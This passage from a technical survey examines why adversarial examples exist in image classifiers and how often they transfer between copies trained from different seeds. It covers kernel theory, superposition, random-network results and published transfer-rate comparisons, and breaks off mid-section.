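For very wide networks there is a formula for the trained classifier, and the seed is almost absent from it. The formula uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how far a change in the weights that raises a network's output $f$ on one input also raises it on another:

$$\Theta(x,x') = \nabla_w f(x)^\top\,\nabla_w f(x')$$

In an ordinary network the kernel changes as the weights $w$ change. In the limit of infinite width, with a suitable initialisation and a small learning rate, it stays constant during training, and it depends on the architecture but not on the particular random weights. If $X$ is the list of training inputs and $Y$ their labels, the average output after full training on a squared-error loss is

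$$f_\infty(x) = \Theta(x,X)^\top\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,Y$$

This is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend on how similar $x$ is to each training input under the kernel. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, differentiated this formula with respect to $x$ and applied the FGSM step to the result. An attacker who knows the architecture and the training data can therefore compute adversarial examples without seeing the target's weights or training a substitute.

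Tests of the method used wide two-layer networks that classified MNIST digits or told cars from aeroplanes in CIFAR-10. The gradients from the formula aligned closely with those of the real networks throughout training. Adversarial examples from the kernel lowered the networks' accuracy about as much as a white-box attack did, eventually to 0%. Since every copy of such a network has nearly the same kernel, adversarial examples made on one copy should fool another copy trained on the same data almost as well as a white-box attack would.

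The seed has some effect, because the formula gives only the mean output, and each real network's output also depends partly on its random starting function. Tsilivis and Kempe often subtracted the network's initial output before making comparisons, which removes some of the variation between copies. The formula also contains the training set, so it does not show directly what happens when copies train on disjoint subsets.

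The kernel results partly support the data view too. Tsilivis and Kempe split the formula into a sum of features, one for each eigenvector of the matrix $\Theta(X,X)$. For a photograph of a car, the first five features looked much the same under seven architectures. If changing the architecture barely changes the leading features, the data must do much to determine them. The network learns these features first, and they tended to be robust. Many of the later ones were useful but easy to reverse.

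Networks used in practice are usually outside this regime. The formula holds only if the kernel stays fixed, but Tsilivis and Kempe found that the kernel of a deep convolutional network changed rapidly at the start of training on CIFAR-10. The near-perfect transfer the formula predicts is therefore best read as a limiting case.

### Alignment after one training step

BenShmuel measured a large early alignment between ordinary networks. In the main experiment, two deep fully connected networks were trained to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, each with the images in a different order. Before training, their adversarial directions were about 90° apart, as expected for unrelated directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Among 100,000 random pairs, the smallest angle was 85.3°. After one training step on different batches of 128 images, the average angle over 100 test images was below 40°. Both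 networks were still at chance accuracy (50%), and one started to improve only at the third step and the other at the tenth.

Convolutional networks also showed the effect, as did a larger network that learned to separate goldfish from white sharks in ImageNet. One step on 128 images teaches a network almost nothing about cats and dogs, so the alignment is hard to attribute to shared knowledge of the classes.

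BenShmuel's explanation has two parts. The first concerns the weights that connect the pixels to the first hidden layer. Each hidden unit has 3,072 of these weights, and a training step changes every unit's weights in similar directions, both within one network and across two networks that see different images. After one step on batches of 30 images, the changes in two separate networks were on average 74° to 76° apart, compared with about 89° for random directions. BenShmuel measured this correlation but did not derive it. A likely reason is that the change to each unit's weights is a weighted sum of the images in the batch, and photographs share features such as broad areas of similar brightness.

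The second part is that the gradient an attacker follows is a combination of these same lists of weights, so if the lists all lean in one direction, the gradient does too. BenShmuel found angles of 66° to 73° between the updated weights and the adversarial directions when the learning rate was large enough to make the step much larger than the initial weights. Two networks whose weights lean the same way will therefore have similar adversarial directions.

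The size of the first step depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies the gradient $g$ by the learning rate $\lambda$, so a small gradient produces a small change. Adam, a common alternative, divides by a running estimate of the gradient's size. On the first step that estimate is just $|g|$, so the update is

$$\Delta w = -\lambda\,\frac{g}{|g|}$$

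On Adam's first step, every weight with a non-zero gradient moves by almost the full learning rate. If the gradient is 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.01, SGD changes the weight by 0.00001 and Adam changes it by 0.01. Under a common initialisation, the weights in a layer with 3,072 inputs have a standard deviation of about 0.018, so Adam's step is more than half the typical size of a weight. BenShmuel also found early alignment with SGD, but the effect was smaller and needed a higher learning rate.

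These angles show only that two networks become sensitive along the same line in input space, not how often adversarial examples transfer between them. BenShmuel replaced every angle above 90° by 180° minus that angle, so two perturbations pointing in nearly opposite directions count as closely aligned. In that case, a perturbation that raises one network's loss would tend to lower the other's. A network at chance accuracy also has few correct answers for an attack to change.

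It is less clear whether this early alignment lasts. BenShmuel trained two pairs of networks to tell aeroplanes from cars, one pair with a learning rate of 0.01 and the other with 0.0001. Both pairs converged to about the same accuracy, but the angle between the two networks' adversarial directions was very different in each pair. BenShmuel suggests that strong early updates may push both networks towards the same solution. But the learning rates differed throughout training, so the early steps may not be the cause. The experiment does show that training settings can change how similar two copies' weaknesses are while the data, architecture and accuracy stay the same.

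### What training leaves unchanged

Training can overwrite the initial weights only in directions in which the data vary. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) studied the other directions in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. They assumed that every input lies in a linear subspace $P$ of the $d$-dimensional input space, with $\ell$ dimensions at right angles to it. Real images come fairly close to this, since 216 of the 3,072 dimensions in CIFAR-10 account for 95% of the variation.

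The updates to a hidden unit's weights are sums of training inputs, so they always lie in $P$. The part of each weight list outside $P$ keeps its random initial value for the whole of training. These leftover weights never affect the output on real data, but they do affect it when an attacker moves the input off the subspace. If a share $q$ of the hidden units is active, the gradient outside $P$ has, with high probability, a length of at least

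$$\sqrt{\frac{q\,\ell}{2d}}$$

With half the units active and 90% of the dimensions outside $P$, the size of the gradient is about 0.47. An input in which each value is around 1 has length about $\sqrt d$, or 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, so a gradient of this size can change the output substantially over a distance that is short compared with the length of the input.

Melamed and colleagues also proved that one direction, built from the leftover weights, can change the label of any input in $P$ if the perturbation is long enough for that input. The proof requires $\ell$ to be much larger than the number of hidden units, which would allow fewer than ten units for inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images. They attribute this restriction to their proof technique.

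This theorem suggests that adversarial examples may not transfer between copies, whereas that of Frei and colleagues suggests they would. One direction again fools many inputs, but here it depends on the network's random starting weights, which differ in a copy trained from another seed. In a space of 2,700 unused dimensions, two independent directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a perturbation that relies on one network's leftover weights should have almost no effect through a copy's leftover weights. Melamed and colleagues did not study transfer, but their result suggests that ordinary training can leave each copy with weaknesses of its own.

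These weaknesses are also easy to shrink. Melamed and colleagues showed that smaller initial weights reduce the gradient outside $P$, as does $L_2$ regularisation, a penalty on large weights that shrinks the leftover part by a constant factor at every step. In experiments on three-layer networks, including one on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions, smaller initial weights in the first layer made the network harder to fool with perturbations outside the subspace but had almost no effect on attacks within it. Both changes should therefore increase the proportion of weaknesses that copies share, because they remove some of those that come from the seed.

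### Features that share dimensions

A newer proposal traces the weakness to the way networks store information. Interpretability researchers often describe a network's internal state as a list of numbers in which each concept, or feature, corresponds to a direction. A network that needs more features than it has dimensions can't put them all at right angles, so activating one also partly activates others. This arrangement is called superposition, and the unwanted overlap is called interference. (This is a narrower sense of "feature" than that of Ilyas and colleagues.)

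*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that the vulnerability of small artificial networks more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. It made only cautious claims about how far this explains adversarial examples in practice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tested the link in toy models and in ResNet18, an image classifier, and concluded that superposition is at least one cause. On this account, adversarial perturbations look like noise because they change many unrelated features that share dimensions with the ones that matter.

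Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out what this implies for transfer. In their artificial task, each input gives amounts of evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most. The network has to squeeze the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. If the matrix $W_e$ does this compression and $w_c$ is the direction from which the network reads class $c$, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the lead of class $b$ over class $a$ by $(w_b - w_a)^\top W_e\,\delta$. The most effective perturbation of a given length is therefore

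$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_b - w_a)$$

PGD found nearly the same perturbations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 to this formula.

An example with four classes and two dimensions shows why the arrangement matters. Both networks below classify the original input as A. They differ only in the positions of C and D, which are swapped.

| Class | Direction in the source | Direction in the copy | Evidence before | Evidence after |
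|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| B | up | up | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| C | left | down | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| D | down | left | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The attack on the source raises the evidence for C and lowers the evidence for D, although neither class is relevant to choosing between A and B. In the source, C points away from A, so adding C weakens A, and removing D strengthens B. The score for A falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the score for B rises from 0 to 0.3. The source therefore answers B, which is wrong because A still has the most evidence. In the copy, the changes cancel, so the scores stay at 0.5 for A and 0 for B, and it still answers A.

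Copies share weaknesses, then, if they arrange their features in the same way. Stevinson and colleagues proved that two networks have identical optimal perturbations if one arrangement is a rotation or reflection of the other. They then tested 45 pairs of seeds under each of three kinds of training data:

| Relation between classes in the data | Transfer rate between seeds |
|---|---|
| Evidence for each class appears independently | 5% |
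| Evidence appears in linked pairs of classes | 33% |
| Evidence for neighbouring classes, in a fixed circular order, tends to appear together | 98% |

Many arrangements work equally well when the evidence is independent, and each seed leads to a different one, but nearly every seed leads to the same arrangement when the data link all the classes. The task and training method were the same in all three cases, so the correlations in the data must account for the difference in transfer.

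The weakness depends on the compression. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it learned to represent the classes at right angles to one another, and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. This account therefore combines the two views, with compression causing the weakness and the data determining whether copies share it.

The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. When that layer had two dimensions, the directions for the ten classes overlapped in almost the same pattern across seeds (correlation 0.99), and the overlap strongly predicted how a perturbation affected classes other than the original and the target (correlation 0.89). With ten dimensions, the seeds still agreed fairly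 well (0.80), but the overlap predicted little about the attacks (0.16). The two-dimensional networks also classified poorly, at 59% accuracy compared with 89%.

A narrow layer isn't necessary. Weight decay shrinks the weights during training, as $L_2$ regularisation does. In vision transformers without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation between overlap and attack effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay may thus have two opposite effects on robustness, since it also removes the leftover weights that Melamed and colleagues studied. Both should make copies' weaknesses more alike.

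The agreement between seeds does not yet establish that adversarial examples transfer between copies of these networks. The proof requires two copies to match both in how they turn pixels into features and in how they read classes from those features, but the comparison covered only the class directions at the output. Two vision transformers could both place cats close to dogs and still respond to different pixel changes.

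## The view that each trained model has its own weaknesses

On the single-model view, nearly every network is vulnerable, but the perturbations that fool it depend on the weights its own training run reached. The leftover random weights that Melamed and colleagues studied are one possible source of these model-specific weaknesses. The broader argument for this view is that adversarial examples arise easily, since networks have them when the training labels are meaningless, and even before any training.

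### One scaling law for many networks

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, measured how much accuracy a network loses under attacks of different sizes. For small budgets $\epsilon$, the loss followed a power law:

$$\text{adversarial error}(\epsilon) \approx A\,\epsilon^{B}$$

The exponent $B$ was between 0.9 and 1.3 for FGSM, for a version of FGSM that limits the perturbation's Euclidean length, and for PGD. An exponent of 1 means that doubling the budget doubles the error. The law held on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for models ranging from linear classifiers to the best image classifiers of the time, and for adversarially trained networks. Even a budget of a fifth of one brightness level per pixel, out of 255, reduced the accuracy of every ImageNet network by 10 to 25 percentage points.

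Cubuk and colleagues shuffled the MNIST labels at random and trained a network until it had memorised all of them. Under FGSM, its error on those training images followed the same power law, with an exponent of 1.2. Random labels have no connection with the images, so this network had no useful features to learn, robust or non-robust.

Their explanation rests on near-ties between scores. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between a network's highest and second-highest scores for an image. Under a small perturbation the scores change almost linearly, so the gap closes at some rate $r$ per unit of $\epsilon$, and the answer changes once $\epsilon$ exceeds $\Delta/r$. If $r$ is replaced by its average over the dataset, then

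$$\text{adversarial error}(\epsilon) \approx \Pr[\Delta \le r\epsilon] \approx C\,r\,\epsilon$$

The last step, with $C$ a constant, requires only that gaps close to zero are about as common as slightly larger ones. Cubuk and colleagues proved this for scores drawn independently at random. With ten scores drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, for instance, the top two are within 0.01 of each other 9.6% of the time and within 0.02 of each other 18.3% of the time. Real networks had nearly the same distribution of small gaps as 5 million sets of random scores. (The "random data" in the paper's summary are these scores. Cubuk and colleagues did not train a network on random images.)

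The derivation applies to attacks that in effect push the image towards the second most likely label, as FGSM and PGD usually do. A one-step attack towards the least likely label had a higher exponent, between 1.8 and 2.5.

The law therefore doesn't require meaningful labels, but it also implies little about a network's particular weaknesses. Any classifier with a smooth spread of gaps would have an exponent of about 1, and the adversarially trained networks had one too. A network's vulnerability depends on the constant $A$, which varied between networks. The formula also doesn't include the direction of a perturbation, so two copies could have the same $A$ and $B$, and even err on the same images, without sharing any perturbations.

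### Adversarial examples before training

A linear function with random weights shows why even an untrained model can be vulnerable to small changes in its input. When the number of dimensions $d$ is large, a random weight vector $w$ is almost at right angles to any given input $x$, so the output $w^\top x$ is typically only about $\|w\|\|x\|/\sqrt d$. Moving the input parallel to $w$ changes the output by $\|w\|$ per unit of distance, so a movement of about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ is enough to reverse the output's sign. For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, where $d = 3{,}072$, that is 1.8% of the input's length.

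Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a similar result for ReLU networks with random weights, provided each layer is much narrower than the one before it. For any fixed non-zero input, following the gradient for a distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors, reverses the output's sign with a probability that approaches 1 as $d$ grows. Since this holds for any fixed input, it holds for most inputs from any distribution. Vulnerability can therefore come from the network, even where some other classifier for the same data would be robust, whereas in the bound for any two accurate classifiers it comes from the distribution of the inputs.

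Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, removed the need for shrinking layers in networks with one hidden layer of $k$ units:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} a_\ell\,\psi(w_\ell^\top x)$$

Here $\psi$ is the activation function, each $w_\ell$ is a random list of weights with length close to 1, and each $a_\ell$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. For an input of length $\sqrt d$, the output and the length of its gradient are both of order 1. The gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than $\sqrt d$, so the network is almost linear over those distances. One gradient step of constant length therefore reverses the sign of the output. The theorems require the width to be less than exponential in $d$, and the ReLU version also requires somewhat more hidden units than input dimensions.

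*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extended the result to a wider range of activation functions. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended it to ReLU networks of any fixed depth. They also proved that the result fails for sufficiently deep random networks, because their output is nearly constant and an attacker cannot reverse its sign.

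The same formula shows why two random networks have unrelated perturbations. The gradient is

$$\nabla f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} a_\ell\,\psi'(w_\ell^\top x)\,w_\ell$$

The gradient of a network with random weights is a sum of its weight vectors with random signs. Bubeck and colleagues showed that the part of the gradient perpendicular to the input $x$ points in a random direction. A second network with independent weights has a different random direction. BenShmuel calculated that the typical angle between two such directions rises from 75.5° in 16 dimensions to 87.9° in 784 and 89.0° in 3,072. A step that reverses the first network's output therefore has almost no effect on the second's, and is as likely to push it away from zero as towards it.

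For ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues noted that one direction, $\sum_\ell a_\ell w_\ell$, works for every input. They connected this with the "universal" perturbations found in practice, which fool many networks on many images. The theorem accounts for transfer across images but not across networks, because the direction is computed from one network's weights and has no particular significance for another network.

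These results concern untrained networks, which have not learned correct answers, so a change in the sign of the output isn't an error. Training also changes the weights, and BenShmuel found that the perturbations of two networks can align after a single training step. Daniely and Schacham measured the distance to adversarial examples in trained networks of two to eight layers that separated even from odd digits. With images scaled to length 28, most of the 1,000 images tested had an adversarial example within a few units. That matches the predicted distance of about 1 fairly well, but it doesn't establish that the cause is the same as in random networks. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay as close to linear as random ones.

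### An attack designed not to transfer

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) looked for weaknesses specific to individual trained networks. He reasoned that an ordinary gradient step probably mixes changes that affect many networks with changes that affect only the one under attack. Suppose an attacker wants a network to label a dog as an aeroplane. Aeroplanes usually appear against a blue sky, so the gradient may make the picture slightly bluer, which would affect any network that has learned about aeroplanes. The rest of the step might exploit accidents of that one network's weights.

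To isolate the second part, he trained the network under attack, $f$, and ten further copies, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, all ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. The altered attack takes PGD steps to reduce

$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

The first term pushes $f$ towards the chosen wrong label $y_{\text{target}}$, as in an ordinary targeted attack. The second keeps the ten copies predicting the correct label $y$. Nakkiran then tested the resulting examples on a newly trained ResNet18 that was not used in the attack, and counted a transfer only if this network predicted the chosen wrong label.

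He also repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which a new network learns from adversarial images labelled with the next class. He scored that network on ordinary test images, first against the correct labels and then against the shifted ones.

| Attack and budget | Fools the source | Transfers to a new copy | Retrained network, correct labels | Retrained network, shifted labels |
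|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ of 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Altered attack, $\ell_\infty$ of 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, Euclidean length of 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Altered attack, Euclidean length of 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With the same budget, the altered attack fooled the source network almost as often as PGD did, but hardly any of its examples transferred. A network trained on those examples learned the visible content of the images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the test in 2026 with a ResNet-50 and found the same pattern. Accuracy on the correct labels fell from 33.4% to 7.8% when the target was the next class, and from 62.0% to 11.3% when the target was random.

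The second term of the attack may complicate the retraining result. It rewards any change that makes the ten copies more confident in the correct label, so an altered dog image may contain extra dog patterns. A network trained to call that image a frog would then learn to associate dog patterns with frogs, which would be another reason for its lower score on the correct labels. The non-transfer result doesn't have this problem, because the attack still found a change that outweighed any such patterns in $f$ and had no comparable effect on a fresh copy.

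Nakkiran also built a dataset that, he argued, has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can separate black from white even when an attacker may change every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is $-1$ and white is $+1$. When a ResNet18 was trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its predictions on almost every test image. The same network was robust after one pass through the data. Fitting the wrong labels had forced its output to change sharply over short distances.

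This weakness comes from overfitting, but separately trained copies could share it. Two copies trained on the same 10,000 images would have to fit the same wrong labels, which might make them vulnerable on similar inputs. Nakkiran did not test transfer on this dataset.

### The reply from Ilyas and colleagues

The original team, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They repeated that useful features explain some adversarial examples but not all, so removing the "bugs" from networks would not remove the vulnerability. They added that the dataset alone need not be responsible, since perhaps only certain architectures can learn those features. They also argued that Nakkiran's result supports them. His attack was designed only to prevent transfer, yet a new network trained on its examples also learned nothing useful. His dataset also fit the trend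 in their earlier comparison of architectures, in which those that learned more from the altered images also showed more transfer.

That is a fair point, since their account predicts that learnability and transfer should disappear together. Another part of the reply is less secure. Engstrom and colleagues argued that if PGD leaked only a little useful signal into the images, a retrained network would still rely mainly on their visible content. Their own retrained network instead did better on the correct labels than on the shifted ones. In Nakkiran's replication, the network also did better on the correct labels for the Euclidean attack (33.2% against 27.3%), but not for the $\ell_\infty$ attack (23.7% against 40.4%). The signal was present in both cases, but under the $\ell_\infty$ attack it was weaker than the visible content.

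The two findings are compatible, and a simple linear model shows how. Suppose two copies have gradients of length 1, and each gradient is the sum of a shared part $s$ and a private part, with all the parts at right angles to one another:

$$g_1 = s + p_1, \qquad g_2 = s + p_2, \qquad \|s\|^2 = q$$

A perturbation of length $\eta$ along $g_1$ changes the first copy's output by $\eta$ and the second's by $q\eta$. A perturbation of the same length along $p_1$ changes the first copy's output by $\sqrt{1-q}\,\eta$ and leaves the second's unchanged. If $q$ is one half, the private direction is 71% as effective against the first copy as the full gradient. An attacker with a perturbation budget somewhat larger than the minimum can therefore fool the first copy without using the shared part. Ordinary PGD follows the full gradient, so it uses both the shared and private parts.

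Nakkiran showed that almost every image had a non-transferring adversarial example within an ordinary perturbation budget, so weaknesses specific to one network are plentiful. He did not show that ordinary attacks mainly find these weaknesses. His own PGD examples transferred with the exact target label 52.1% and 82.5% of the time, compared with about 11% if a fooled copy chose among the nine wrong labels at random. Ilyas and colleagues showed that ordinary attacks change patterns that other networks also use, but we can't tell from their experiments how much of a network's vulnerability would remain without those patterns.

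### How often ordinary attacks use private weaknesses

For each successful attack on a ResNet-50, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* measured how far the perturbation moved the average output of four copies trained from other seeds. It compared this shift with the usual difference between real images of the two classes. A perturbation that caused a shift of less than a tenth of that difference counts as essentially private to the attacked network. The paper compared ordinary training with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

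| Budget ($\ell_\infty$) | Accuracy left, ordinary training | Private share of successful attacks, ordinary training | Private share, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

With the smallest budget, most of the attacks that succeeded were private. At 8/255, the budget at which Nakkiran's altered attack made non-transferring examples for nearly every image, ordinary PGD made almost none. Private weaknesses still exist at that size, but the gradient leads elsewhere. (The 0.2% does not imply near-perfect transfer, because a perturbation can move the copies' outputs without making them give the target label.)

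SAM more than halved the private share at the smallest budget, but the average perturbation needed to fool the network through features the copies share stayed at a Euclidean length of 0.38. This is good evidence that the private and shared weaknesses are different, whatever the source of the shared one.

The examples designed not to transfer were also fragile. After the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training, the network gave 3.9% of them the target label and 85.7% the correct label. Under the same changes, 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples kept their target label.

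### Existence and sharing

The existence of adversarial examples in a network and their transfer between its copies need separate explanations. If a network's output is nearly linear around an image and the gap between its top scores is small compared with its gradient, a small perturbation will change its answer. Random networks meet these conditions without any data. But the conditions don't imply that the same perturbation will work on two networks, and independent random networks do not share such perturbations.

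Copies of a network share weaknesses only if something makes separate training runs sensitive in the same directions. The data or the training procedure may do this, but the fact that every copy is vulnerable doesn't show that either does. Accurate models can also have different weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues trained linear and quadratic models on images with an artificial clue, and both were accurate but vulnerable to different perturbations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* reports a similar result for networks trained with and without labels. Their representations work well on the same natural images, but adversarial examples transfer poorly between them.

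Cubuk and colleagues added a training penalty that widened the gap between a network's top two scores. The networks became better at resisting white-box attacks, but not significantly better at resisting black-box attacks, which are made without access to the target's weights.

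## How much transfers when only the seed changes

Published transfer rates between copies trained on the same data with different seeds range from about 1% to nearly 100%. Most of that variation comes from differences in the attack and the training recipe.

Kurakin and colleagues used two copies of Inception v3. Mądry and colleagues used a small residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, and a version ten times as wide. In *TREND* (2020), Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues trained ten copies of ResNet18, a residual network, and ten of each of two versions of VGG11, an older design without this addition. They tested each copy's adversarial examples on the other nine, giving 90 source-target pairs per setting. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici tested one network's examples on 100 copies. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production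 Malware Detection System* (2025), Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues studied a file-type classifier instead of an image classifier.

| Study | Networks and data | Attack and budget | What the rate divides by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | Inception v3, ImageNet | FGSM, 16/255 | Images the source classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after | 56–58% |
| | | I-FGSM, 16/255 | Same | 41–46% |
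| | | I-FGSM towards the least likely label, 16/255 | Same | 13–15% |
| Mądry and colleagues | Small residual network, CIFAR-10 | FGSM, 8/255 | All test images, counting every target error | 67.1% |
| | | PGD, 8/255 | Same | 93.4% |
| | Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | FGSM, 8/255 | Same | 78.7% |
| | | PGD, 8/255 | Same | 100.0% |
| Ravikumar and colleagues | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | PGD, 8/255 | Images both copies classified correctly and on which the attack fooled the source | 89.9% |
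| | VGG11, CIFAR-10 | PGD, 8/255 | Same | 58.6% |
| | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner, minimum distortion | Same | 3.9% |
| Katzir and Elovici | Convolutional network, MNIST | HopSkipJump, close to the boundary | All examples that fooled the source | 8% |
| | VGG19, CIFAR-10 | Same | Same | 36% |
| Nasr and colleagues | File-type classifier | Gradient-based, fixed budget | All attacked files | 35% |

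Mądry and colleagues reported the copy's remaining accuracy (6.6% and 0.0% under PGD), so the table gives 100% minus that accuracy. The rates from Ravikumar and colleagues are for networks trained with SGD.

### What the exact architecture adds

Kurakin and colleagues trained two copies of Inception v3 and a third version with a different activation function, the ELU, which returns small negative values where a ReLU returns zero. They also trained Inception v4, a later design from the same family. The following rates are averages of the results with each of the two Inception v3 copies as the source.

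| Target | FGSM | I-FGSM | I-FGSM, least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other copy of Inception v3 | 57% | 43.5% | 14% |
| Inception v3 with ELU | 58.5% | 42.5% | 13% |
| Inception v4 | 49% | 31.5% | 9.5% |

Changing the activation function made no measurable difference. Each FGSM rate is based on several hundred successful attacks, so its standard error is about two percentage points, and the first two rows differ by less than that.

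Moving to Inception v4 lowered the rates by a further 4.5 to 12 points. The change of seed accounts for most of the total drop between attacking the source itself and attacking Inception v4: 84% with FGSM, 82% with I-FGSM and 95% with the least-likely attack. Some of the remaining drop reflects how hard Inception v4 is to fool, since examples made on it fooled the Inception v3 copies more often (52%, 37% and 12.5%) than examples made on them fooled it.

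These architectures are closely related, so the result doesn't extend to every change of architecture. Ravikumar and colleagues compared residual networks with VGG networks and concluded that a mismatch between source and target architectures considerably reduces transfer. But an independently trained copy of the target isn't always the best source. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, PGD examples from the wide network left the small network with 1.4% accuracy, compared with 6.6% for examples from an independently trained copy of the small network.

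Newer benchmarks often lack this comparison. Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark covers one copy each of four convolutional networks and four vision transformers, and by default makes its adversarial examples on ResNet-50. It has no second ResNet-50, so readers can't tell how much of the loss comes from the architecture and how much from the seed. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, also from 2026, used reseeded copies of ResNet-50, but it measured private weaknesses rather than transfer rates. The image results in the first table date from 2016 to 2021, and none is for a vision transformer.

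### Why the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 results differ

Mądry and colleagues found that PGD examples fooled nearly every copy on nearly every image. Kurakin and colleagues found that I-FGSM, the attack in their study most similar to PGD, transferred less than half the time. Several obvious explanations do not account for this difference.

The counting convention explains little of the gap between ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Under the convention that Mądry and colleagues used, the I-FGSM transfer rate on ImageNet was 50% and 51% in the two directions, compared with 93.4% and 100% on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget doesn't explain the gap either, because the ImageNet attack could change each pixel by twice as much, which should have increased transfer. When Kurakin and colleagues raised the budget from 8 to 16, the number of successful attacks on the source grew by less than 1%, but the number that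 transferred grew by more than 20%.

The number of classes is another possible explanation, since ImageNet has 1,000 and CIFAR-10 has ten. Ravikumar and colleagues repeated their experiments on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and images the same size as CIFAR-10's. The extra classes had no consistent effect on the PGD transfer rate between copies. The rate hardly changed for ResNet18 (88.5% against 89.9%), fell from 83.0% to 71.5% for VGG11 with batch normalisation (a layer that rescales internal values during training), and rose from 58.6% to 66.4% for plain VGG11.

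Two explanations have better support. One is architecture. On CIFAR-10, with the same attack, optimizer and count, the rate was 31 points higher for ResNet18 than for VGG11. Ravikumar and colleagues found that residual networks were the easiest targets for transferred examples, and Mądry and colleagues used residual networks. The other is the dataset. Ravikumar and colleagues also compared architectures on ImageNet and reported a significant drop in transfer across the board, but they didn't isolate the reason. ImageNet photographs have far more pixels, which might leave more room for changes that matter to only one network, but the images, the amount of training data and the training schedule all differ.

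The strength of the attack on the source also contributes. I-FGSM raised the source's error to only 78–79% on ImageNet, whereas seven-step PGD raised the small CIFAR-10 network's error to 98.8%. Counting only the attacks that succeeded on the source removes most of this effect, but the ImageNet transfer rate is still 41–46%.

Kurakin and colleagues noticed that their strongest attack on the source network transferred least. They suggested that strength and transferability may be inversely related, perhaps because iterative attacks overfit to one network's parameters, but they didn't study this further. The relation did not hold in the CIFAR-10 results, where PGD was both stronger on the source and transferred better than FGSM. PGD examples computed on a copy cut the target's accuracy to 6.6%, while FGSM examples computed on the target itself cut it to 27.5%.

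Kurakin and colleagues repeated the ImageNet comparison for top-5 errors, where a network errs only if the correct label is missing from its five most likely answers. FGSM fools the source less often than I-FGSM, but its examples still transferred about half the time (50–51%), while the rate for I-FGSM dropped to 15–16%. Most I-FGSM examples that removed the correct label from the source's top five left it in the copy's, which may be what overfitting looks like.

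The 100% transfer rate on CIFAR-10 is best read as "very high". The wide network kept 4.1% accuracy under a white-box PGD attack but 0.0% under PGD examples made on its copy. With FGSM, the figures were 32.7% and 21.3% respectively. The white-box success rate therefore isn't an upper limit on transfer here. Mądry and colleagues don't discuss this, but a likely cause is that a very confident network has a loss close to zero, so its gradient is too small to guide the attack, while a perturbation made on another network avoids the problem.

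### The seed compared with the optimizer

Ravikumar and colleagues concluded that initialisation plays no significant role in transfer, while the choice of optimizer does. Their evidence on initialisation is that the transfer rate varied little among the 90 pairs of seeds. For ResNet18 trained with SGD, the standard deviation was 1.1 points around a mean of 89.9%. This shows that transfer depends little on which two seeds are used, but changing the seed still makes some attacks fail. With VGG11, only 59% of the attacks that succeeded on the source model also succeeded on a copy trained from a different seed.

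The effect of the optimizer is much larger than the variation between pairs. These are the PGD transfer rates on CIFAR-10:

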